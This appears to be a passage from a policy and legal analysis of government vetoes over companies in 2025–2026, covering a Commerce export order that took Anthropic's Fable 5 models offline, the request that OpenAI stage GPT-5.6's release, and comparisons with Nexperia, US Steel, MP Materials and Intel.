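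By then Anthropic had promised to give officials early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. It had also promised to assign staff to help with the tests, tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research.

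These promises built on nearly two years of joint testing, so Anthropic might have made some of them anyway. They still go further than Biden's 2023 order, which did not ask for access to the models. Officials obtained that access even though no statute requires it. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

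Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined Fable 5's safeguards during the talks. Anthropic says they found both the original and the improved versions extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, their assessment supports the new classifier but makes the original order harder to justify.

### The legal grounds Lutnick cited

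Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can send to a single company under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The letter is private, the licence requirement applies at once, and Commerce doesn't have to seek public comment. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

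Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of Commerce's export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

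Neither the military-intelligence rule nor the provision on emerging technologies fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but Lutnick's order also covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give Commerce some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that concern. The provision on emerging technologies applies to technologies the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice, but Lutnick's order came three days after Anthropic released the models.

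Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about this on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the required process, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether officials had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions removed. They requested answers by 26 June, and Lutnick began to relax the order that day.

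### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export-control law covers some conversations held entirely inside the United States. If an American company shows a Chinese engineer in California the design of a controlled machine, the regulations treat this as an export to China, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule is sensible in that case because the engineer can take the knowledge home.

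A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Giving a foreign employee a copy of the model weights would probably qualify. An ordinary user of Fable 5 never receives the weights, because Anthropic's servers run the model and return only its answers.

Commerce's past statements are the best evidence that this is not an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it explained that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote access. The bill would have little point if Commerce already had that power.

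Commerce could answer that access to a model lets users copy some of its abilities. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds to this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that customers run, but the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

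Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government: some of Fable 5's answers might meet the regulations' definition of technology, which is information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If the model writes a working attack for a foreign user, the answer could itself be the export, unlike a recipe or a contract summary. To justify a total ban on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves and did not identify any dangerous outputs.

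So Commerce had a strong case for controlling the weights but a weak one for controlling ordinary use. Switching to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would not have fixed that weakness, because the act has an exception for information, which had defeated the TikTok bans.

### What a court could review

Congress exempted these orders from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company can't use that statute to argue that officials gave no adequate reason, ignored the evidence or treated similar companies differently. Anthropic's best objections, that Lutnick had not explained himself and that rival models could do the same things, were both of this kind.

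A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution. It can also claim that the agency acted entirely outside its legal powers, but judges set a very high standard for that. In 2025 the Supreme Court likened this type of claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of a football game. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, brought such a claim before the D.C. Circuit in 2022, after Commerce put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. The company argued that Commerce could not blacklist anyone over human rights. Judge Katsas, who wrote this year's ruling against Anthropic, held that the company had to show a violation of a clear and mandatory limit in the statute.

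Under that standard, Commerce could defend a fairly strained reading of "release". If it skipped the process for identifying emerging technologies, that might be easier to attack, because a required procedure looks more like a clear limit. Anthropic would have been in a stronger position under IEEPA, because the Administrative Procedure Act had let Judge Beetlestone review Commerce's TikTok list.

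Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June over losing access to Fable 5. It called the loss "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that Fable's output is protected informational material. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Courts often dismiss a case once the challenger has got what it wanted, so they may never rule on an order that lasts less than three weeks.

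### The voluntary testing order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed an executive order meant to handle this kind of problem without compulsion. It lets developers volunteer to give federal agencies access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before a broader release. It does not give officials the power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials had argued for weeks about how strict and how mandatory the testing should be.

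The order told agencies to design the testing process by August, so Anthropic and OpenAI had no process to follow in June. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so developers could not check in advance what would satisfy the government.

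### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, was almost ready when Anthropic's models went offline. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release it at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

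Lutnick also discussed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June, 12 days after his letter to Anthropic. According to Axios' source, he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Trump's order had not given anyone the power to approve a model. But Altman knew that Lutnick had just used export controls against Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, so Lutnick did not need to mention them.

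OpenAI launched the limited version on 26 June. It sent officials the names of proposed customers, and they gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary and as the quickest way to a wider release, but added that it should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI judged that the model had not reached the most serious level of cyber risk. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one.

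The broad release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and praised the government's technical ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. The delay may have made the model safer, but outsiders cannot check because Altman did not list the changes.

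It is hard to say how much the Anthropic order influenced OpenAI. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI also had other reasons to want good relations with the government, and offered it equity days later. But OpenAI agreed to a restriction it disliked while a competitor's product was offline, and its executives must have considered what might happen if they refused.

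Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, called this informal system a "backdoor licensing regime" built from older powers. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, complained that it had no consistent rules or firm limits. They have a point, since a company that officials turn down has no published standard to cite and nobody to appeal to.

### When a request becomes coercion

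American officials may try to persuade companies, but the First Amendment forbids them from using threats to suppress speech. The Supreme Court applied this rule to informal pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had written to book distributors about titles it considered unsuitable for young people, reminding them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. The Court found that this was an unlawful system of censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban a book.

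The leading recent case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, met executives of the insurer Lloyd's after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. According to the National Rifle Association, she told them she would overlook unrelated breaches of insurance law if they stopped serving gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment, because officials may not threaten a company to punish or suppress someone else's views.

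The test is whether the official's conduct, taken in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action. Judges commonly consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

For OpenAI, only the second consideration clearly suggests coercion, because Lutnick had real power over the company and had just used it on a competitor. The reports describe requests and discussions but no explicit threat, and OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. The officials' stated concern was also hacking, whereas Vullo allegedly wanted to weaken an organisation because of its politics. Even if a judge accepted that releasing an AI model is a form of speech, OpenAI would struggle to show that officials were trying to suppress a viewpoint.

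OpenAI could not easily have used the Administrative Procedure Act either, because a company can generally challenge only a final decision that creates legal obligations, and a request creates none. Customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6 would also have to show that the government caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court rejected a case by social media users who said officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The users had not shown that the government, rather than the platforms' own policies, caused the removals. OpenAI's customers would have better evidence, because the company said publicly that it was acting at the government's request, but they would still need a judge to act within 13 days.

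Lawsuits over informal pressure can also take years and achieve little. The NRA won in the Supreme Court six years after Vullo's meeting with Lloyd's, but in 2025 an appeals court ruled that she was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the administration again chose a voluntary agreement. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the four layers of safeguards the companies accepted:

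- controls on their models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The government doesn't choose the auditor or prescribe a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The signatories did not agree to seek permission before releasing a model. The accord gives the government less control over releases than it exercised in June, but it doesn't limit Commerce's power to send another letter.

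OpenAI has since acted on the part about outside auditors. In November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire and linked them to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose these evaluators, and they cannot stop a launch.

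Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the case for excluding it. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due around 1 February 2027. On 5 November the Justice Department created a task force to work with Clayton against foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). Neither body has announced a rule for releasing models.

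The government's technical testers may be losing some of their independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI, since renamed, to report informally to one of its offices. The centre has $10 million a year and no permanent director, and Congress began asking in August why it had stopped publishing its safety reports, according to América TeVé's Spanish version of the story, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. In another dispute like the one over Fable 5, outsiders may find it even harder to tell whether officials acted on the testers' findings.

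### The order and the request on the five yardsticks

| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What it reached | Foreigners' use of two models; in practice, everyone's | The choice of customers before general release |
| Finding | A national security risk, which Lutnick did not explain | None |
| Speed | Hours | In place on launch day |
| Review | Constitutional claims, or a clear breach of the statute | Very little unless officials make a threat |
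| Publicity | Anthropic announced it; Commerce did not publish the letter | Reporters and OpenAI disclosed it |

Together, the order and the request gave the government what amounted to a veto over releases. Officials kept one model off the market for 18 days and controlled who could use another for 13, without needing a share in either company. Lutnick was even able to withdraw a model already on sale.

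This veto has gaps that a veto share might not have. Lutnick's order applied only to foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked its users' nationality, and had enough American staff to run the model, could have kept serving the domestic market. The request to OpenAI worked because the company agreed to it. If OpenAI had refused, officials would have had to use the same doubtful reading of export law or find another power.

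Commerce had to meet stricter legal requirements on paper to issue the order than officials did to make the request, but the difference mattered little to the companies. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic contained no facts the company could dispute, and nobody was required to give OpenAI any.

The public learned of both interventions mainly from the companies and the press. Commerce keeps "is informed" letters private, and Bloomberg published this one four days after Lutnick sent it. Anthropic had little choice but to disclose the order, since its customers had already lost access to the models. OpenAI could have said much less. Developers sometimes limit a launch voluntarily, as Anthropic did with an earlier version of Mythos in April, so without the leak and OpenAI's statement, the public might have mistaken the delay the government requested for ordinary caution.

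## Vetoes in use in 2025: Nexperia under an emergency law, US Steel under a golden share

In September 2025, two governments used vetoes to stop foreign-owned companies from moving production. Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economy minister, issued an emergency order under a 1952 law that gave him a veto over major decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia. In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the head of US Steel and threatened to use the government's golden share to keep an Illinois mill working. The US government already had its veto, which it had obtained three months earlier as a condition of the company's takeover.

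### The order against Nexperia

Nexperia makes basic chips that car and electronics companies use in large numbers. Its headquarters are in Nijmegen, and the Chinese company Wingtech has owned most of it since December 2019. It produces silicon wafers mainly in Germany and Britain, then ships them to Asia, where its plants cut them into chips, which they package and test. Before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

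In *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, Karremans (2025) gave parliament a timeline of his decision. On 18 September, his ministry received the first reports that Nexperia was improperly moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company that its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, controlled and mostly owned. Officials also learned of advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European factories and research sites once enough had been transferred. Karremans decided in principle to intervene on 25 September and issued the order on 30 September.

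Zhang and Wingtech dispute this account. Their lawyers described Zhang in court as a successful businessman guiding Nexperia through geopolitical trouble, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

The Goods Availability Act lets a minister give orders to the owner of goods if he thinks this is necessary to keep them available in preparation for emergencies. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* explains that such an order might forbid the owner to use up certain goods or require it to keep them in a particular place. Those examples concern physical goods, but Karremans applied the law to Nexperia's factories, technology and know-how. No minister had used it since 1952.

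Three members of parliament asked Karremans which emergency had justified the order (*Vragen van de leden Verouden, Kouwenhoven en Saris*, 2025). He answered that the Act requires only a conceivable emergency, not a specific one in prospect, and that a serious threat to the country's economic security can qualify. On that reading, the threshold is about as low as the one in Title I of the Defense Production Act.

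The order lasted up to a year and barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel. The company needed the government's consent to relocate parts of the business, dismiss executives or make other major strategic decisions, according to Mishra (2025), *European vehicle production at risk after Nexperia governance dispute*. Karremans could block or reverse a decision if it might harm the company, its future as a Dutch and European business, or Europe's chip supply, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Ordinary production and exports had to continue.

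Karremans rejected reports that the Netherlands had taken control of Nexperia. In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament of 19 November, he described the state as a supervisor that could assess decisions and stop them where necessary. That description is partly fair, because the company's managers still ran it. But the order covered changes to the company's assets, operations and staff, and very few strategic decisions leave all of these unchanged. It gave Karremans something close to a golden share that covered a very long list of decisions and was limited to one year.

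### The court case that ran alongside it

On 1 October, the day after the order, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to investigate the company. This court handles disputes about how companies are run. It suspended Zhang almost immediately. After a hearing the following week, it appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator. Wingtech's holding company still owned the shares but had lost its majority of the votes.

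The government has always said that the court case was separate from the minister's order. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal agrees, stating in *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* that the order played no role in its decision to open an investigation.

The two were legally separate but closely connected in practice. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the state had joined the case as an interested party and supported the directors' requests. One reason the court later gave for doubting Nexperia's management was its failure to keep agreements with the economy ministry. Karremans cited the court's measures as one reason he could suspend his order. The court also intervened much more heavily in the company than he had, removing the chief executive and taking away the owner's votes.

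### China's export controls

On 4 October, Chinese officials told the Dutch that export controls would take effect that day, requiring Nexperia's Chinese sites to get a licence to supply customers. Slow and uncertain licensing led to shortages that forced some customers to stop production. Honda halted work on some cars, and Mercedes-Benz was among the companies looking for other suppliers. The European car makers' association had warned that month that chips could run short (Hoefnagel, 2025, *Government intervention at Nexperia leads to concerns over chip shortages*).

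Beijing may have been responding to more than the Dutch order. By 4 October, the court had also suspended Zhang. The Dutch economy ministry later claimed that Wingtech itself had urged the Chinese government to impose the controls, according to ANP's *Staat pleit voor verlengen ingreep ondernemingskamer bij Nexperia*.

Karremans had intervened to protect Europe's supply of chips, but within weeks European companies were short of them. He argued that the alternative was worse, because Zhang would soon have moved Nexperia's European production abroad and left Europe completely dependent on other countries for this type of chip. Avoiding that could justify a few weeks of shortages, but outsiders have no good way to check whether it did, because he refused to publish the legal advice behind the order or to say in any detail what disruption he had expected.

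The United States was also involved. It was introducing its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies such as Wingtech, and the Dutch wanted an exemption for Nexperia. The Enterprise Chamber found signs that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy because of the threat of sanctions. Karremans insisted that he had acted without instructions from any other country.

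The United States then helped to resolve the shortage. Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in late October, and on 1 November the White House announced arrangements for Nexperia's exports from China to resume. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after 50 days. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls the suspension a constructive step in response to China's goodwill. Karremans also told parliament that Nexperia showed no sign of continuing the conduct that had led him to act. He kept one requirement, that Nexperia tell him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

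Dassen, a member of parliament for the party Volt, reminded the Dutch lower house that Karremans had suspended the order less than a week after telling the Guardian he would do it all again.

### What has happened to Nexperia since

The dispute continued after the suspension ended the minister's veto. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its own measures in place. It said a rift between Nexperia's Chinese divisions and the rest of the company had badly disrupted production. In June an advocate general, an independent adviser to the Dutch Supreme Court, recommended upholding five of the Enterprise Chamber's earlier rulings, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Advocaat-generaal*.

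Nexperia's Chinese arm and the rest of the company have since been building independent supply chains. By September 2026 the Chinese arm had found new sources of wafers and resumed operations in Dongguan, while the rest was adding capacity in Malaysia, the Philippines and elsewhere. Wingtech is suing Nexperia and others for 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, for enforcing the Dutch restrictions (China Daily, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). Nexperia is suing Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, accusing them of setting up a competing supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

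On 11 November 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or face fines of up to €300 million. It confirmed that the officials it had appointed could look for long-term solutions. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials will ask investors about buying a majority or minority stake. According to Wingtech, the officials had already proposed leaving Wingtech with the Chinese companies and giving outside investors control of everything else. The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech and say they aren't currently preparing to sell a majority stake. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

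Karremans's order could last at most one year, a term that ended on 30 September 2026 unless the suspension paused it. The Enterprise Chamber's measures have no fixed end date. A government that wants a temporary veto can therefore start, or at least become part of, a much longer dispute over who controls the company.

### How Washington got its share in US Steel

The US government obtained its veto over US Steel by threatening to block a sale. Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy the company in December 2023, and President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025 under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the provision on foreign takeovers. Trump had also opposed the deal, but he ordered a new review.

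Trump changed his position after Nippon promised to invest more in US Steel's plants and accepted a golden share, according to *U.S. Steel Changes Course, Will Keep Processing Raw Steel at Granite City*. Nippon also signed a national security agreement, a contract in which a foreign buyer accepts conditions in return for approval. It completed the $14.1 billion purchase in June 2025.

Lutnick announced that the share was perpetual and listed the decisions that would need the consent of the president or someone he chose:

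- changing US Steel's name, or moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or its legal home out of the United States
- cutting or delaying $14 billion of promised investment
- moving production or jobs abroad
- closing or idling plants before agreed dates, except for normal temporary stoppages
- certain decisions on pay, pricing, foreign sourcing and acquisitions.

To block a takeover under section 721, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might harm national security. In exchange for Trump's approval to buy US Steel, Nippon gave him a permanent veto that requires no such finding. He would not have the opportunity to make a similar deal over an American AI developer unless a foreign investor wanted to buy into it.

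### The reversal at Granite City

US Steel shut down the last two blast furnaces at its Granite City mill, near St Louis, in 2019 and 2023. The mill then stopped making raw steel and only processed slabs from elsewhere. In early September 2025, the company told the mill's roughly 800 workers that this processing would stop in November. It planned to move the work to its Gary Works in Indiana but keep paying the Granite City workers, according to SteelOrbis' *US Steel decides to keep Granite City Works operating*.

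When Lutnick learned of the plan, he called US Steel's chief executive, Dave Burritt. Lutnick said he would not let operations stop and that Trump would use the golden share, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Fortune (2025). In a CNBC interview, Lutnick called the idea of paying people at an idle plant "nonsense".

US Steel gave way within days, saying on 19 September that it would keep supplying slabs to Granite City indefinitely. The Journal reported Lutnick's call the same day. On 22 September the White House confirmed the intervention and said it had acted under the national security agreement, according to the Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025).

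Some reports said that Trump had invoked the share. The White House said more precisely, in a statement quoted by TTNews, that it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". In a formal veto, US Steel would have asked for consent and the president would have refused it. The press accounts describe a phone call and a threat. Neither the company nor the government appears to have published a written request or refusal, so it is not publicly known whether any formal document exists.

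It is also unclear whether the share covered this decision. US Steel could have argued that it was keeping the plant and its workforce, and was only moving some work to another American mill. It may have planned to keep paying the workers to support this argument. The government could have answered that a mill with no steel to process is idle, even if its workers are still paid. The government's reading seems more natural, but the answer would depend on the agreed dates and exceptions, and US Steel backed down before anyone had to interpret them.

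US Steel never said that it reversed its plan because of Lutnick's call. *USS to continue production at Granite City after 'golden share' pressure* (Cowden, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's goal had been "to maintain flexibility". Local politicians had also campaigned against the plan, and Representative Nikki Budzinski credited their pressure for the reversal. The White House also had a reason to claim credit. Still, US Steel was probably responding to the call, since it reversed its plan within days.

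It is harder to say how much of that was due to the share. Burritt might have listened to a commerce secretary who had no veto, because US Steel benefits from American tariffs on its foreign competitors and Nippon had just spent a year and a half trying to win over the government. The share added a legal threat that Lutnick could make without first finding a statute that covered slab processing.

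### Comparing one case with one case

These two cases differ in too many ways to show that emergency orders provoke retaliation and golden shares work quietly. Nexperia's Chinese owner fought the Dutch intervention, while US Steel's owner is from an allied country and had accepted the veto in advance. The governments also had different aims. Karremans was trying to stop an alleged transfer of a company's technology and production abroad, and Lutnick wanted to keep one mill with 800 workers running.

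China could also hurt the Netherlands easily, because most of Nexperia's finished chips were shipped from a plant in China. If the Dutch government had held a golden share in Nexperia and used it against Zhang, Beijing might well have reacted the same way. Japan had no comparable leverage over Granite City and little reason to seek it. An AI developer would be more exposed to such retaliation if it depended on datacentres or suppliers in a country that opposed the veto.

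Officials may also be able to use the US Steel golden share through phone calls without anyone outside finding out, so Granite City could be the only time they have used it or just the only time someone told a newspaper. With those cautions, the five yardsticks still help to separate differences due to the legal form of each veto from those due to the circumstances.

The Dutch order had the wider reach on paper, since it covered almost any significant change at Nexperia, but it could last no more than a year. It was also weak outside Europe, because Karremans could require exports to continue but couldn't make China allow them. The golden share in US Steel covers fewer decisions but has no end date. The mill it protected was in Illinois, where no other government could interfere.

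Karremans had to decide that his order was necessary to keep goods available in an emergency, and later defend that view in parliament. Before calling Burritt, Lutnick needed only a plausible claim that the decision was on the golden share's list, and didn't have to establish anything about national security.

The two vetoes took about the same amount of time. Karremans issued his order 12 days after the first reports reached his ministry, and US Steel reversed its Granite City plan about two weeks after announcing it. An emergency law can therefore be about as quick as a standing veto if one minister can use it alone, although Karremans also had to prepare a formal order and consult senior colleagues.

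The Dutch government said from the start that anyone affected could object to the order and go to court. The Enterprise Chamber did not rule on whether the order was lawful. US Steel could perhaps have asked a court whether its charter required consent for moving slab work, but that would have meant fighting the government over a single plant three months after the takeover. There may also have been no decision to challenge, since Trump never formally refused consent.

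The contrast in publicity is smaller than it first appears. Karremans published his reasons, but he had meant to keep the whole case secret. He told parliament that he deals with many company cases and all stay confidential. According to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the order became public on 12 October, 12 days after he issued it, because Wingtech disclosed it and the effects of China's export controls were spreading. He published a statement that day and wrote to parliament two days later. In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), he says he felt compelled to make the statement.

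In both cases, someone other than the government that intervened made the intervention public. The formal order in the Nexperia case had a date, a legal basis and a minister's signature. Members of parliament used it to get a timeline, a debate, a confidential briefing and answers to 35 written questions, though many of those answers were evasive. A member of Congress who wanted to examine the Granite City veto would have to start with a phone call between two people and a White House statement issued after the company had backed down.

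## State shareholdings bought or proposed, from MP Materials to the AI developers

In June 2025, Trump used the Defense Production Act's takeover provision to obtain the golden share in US Steel. A month later, the Pentagon used another part of the Act to buy a stake in the mining company MP Materials. By late November 2026, the government had taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. OpenAI has offered the government shares, and Trump has said he might take some in Anthropic, but neither company has announced a deal.

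### What the Pentagon bought in MP Materials

MP Materials mines rare earths in California and makes magnets used in motors and weapons. The Defense Department agreed to pay $400 million for preferred stock, which it can convert into about 13.3 million ordinary shares. It also received a warrant, which lets it buy roughly another 11.2 million shares within ten years. The price is fixed at $30.03 a share in both cases. MP Materials (2025) put the total at 15% of its existing shares, enough to make the department its largest shareholder. Once the new shares were issued, the department would hold about 13% of all shares.

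The Pentagon also guaranteed the company a minimum of $110 a kilogram for its main rare-earth product for ten years. If the market price is $60, the Pentagon pays the $50 difference. If the price is $130, the Pentagon gets 30% of the $20 excess, or $6. The Pentagon lent the company $150 million and promised that every magnet from a planned new factory would have a buyer.

*Inside the MP Materials Deal*, by Mason, Sainz and colleagues, traces the price guarantee and the magnet commitment to section 303 of the DPA, which requires the president to determine that American industry can't otherwise meet the need in time. It attributes the package as a whole to Title III "and other authorities", with much of the money coming from the 2025 budget law. The legal basis for buying shares is therefore less clear than for buying magnets. MP Materials warned its investors about the "unconventional use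 of DPA Title III authority" and said that someone might challenge the deal.

Title III doesn't let the government order a company to issue shares, so it needed MP Materials' consent. The company had good reason to agree because Chinese competitors could undercut it. An AI developer with plenty of private investors would need the Pentagon's money less. The president must also determine that there is a shortage, which would be hard to justify for AI models when several American companies are competing to sell them. He could make a better case for chips or datacentres, or waive the determination in a national emergency.

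The Pentagon's rights go well beyond its votes. MP Materials needs the Pentagon's consent to nominate a foreign citizen to the board and to make certain deals involving the company's shares or assets. The company must also oppose any non-citizen whom other shareholders nominate, end its share buybacks and stop selling to certain foreign customers. The contract therefore gives the Pentagon a limited veto without a golden share. These rights mainly concern foreign influence and ownership, and don't let the Pentagon decide how the company runs its mine.

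### Intel's grants become shares

The government got its stake in the chipmaker Intel without using an emergency power. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later, Trump announced that Tan had agreed to give the government about 10% of the company.

The government paid for its Intel shares mostly with money it had already awarded. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice it filed for investors, lists $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The Commerce Department would pay out only if Intel issued shares. Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million, and in return Commerce released it from most of its obligations under the grant agreement.

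The government has no seat on Intel's board, as Chowdhry (2025), in *Intel*, notes. It must also vote its shares as the board recommends, except on proposals that would:

- breach the share agreement
- materially harm Intel's relationship with the government
- materially harm Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement.

The second exception could cover a lot, but even then the government has only 9.9% of the votes. On everything else, its shares strengthen the existing management. Intel warned its other shareholders that this would reduce their influence over who sits on the board.

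The deal also discourages Intel from selling its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. If Intel's share of that business falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, valued the government's holding at roughly $41 billion, or about $95 a share. At that price, the government would pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $22.8 billion, a gain of $18 billion largely at the other shareholders' expense. Intel can still sell the foundry business, but the rise in its share price since the deal has made the penalty much larger.

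These limits apply to the government as a shareholder, not as a regulator. Intel said the stake, together with the government's power over laws affecting the company, might "substantially limit" its future deals. The president had also just demanded Tan's resignation, so Tan might take a call from the White House seriously whether or not Commerce had promised to vote with the board.

The administration has since taken shares in other companies in return for grants. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give $2 billion to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). Offering grants gives the government little leverage over companies that don't want public money.

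### Three proposals for AI developers

The proposals for AI developers in 2026 were mostly about sharing the industry's profits. Only Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal included a way for the government to block a company's decisions.

| Proposal | Who would hold the shares | What the holder could block | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's "partnership" | Not specified | Nothing announced | No deal announced |
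| OpenAI's offer of about 5% | A public fund or accounts for households | Nothing announced | No deal announced |
| Sanders's 50% tax, payable in shares | A federal fund under a seven-member commission | Anything needing a majority of shareholder votes | No sign of a vote in Congress |

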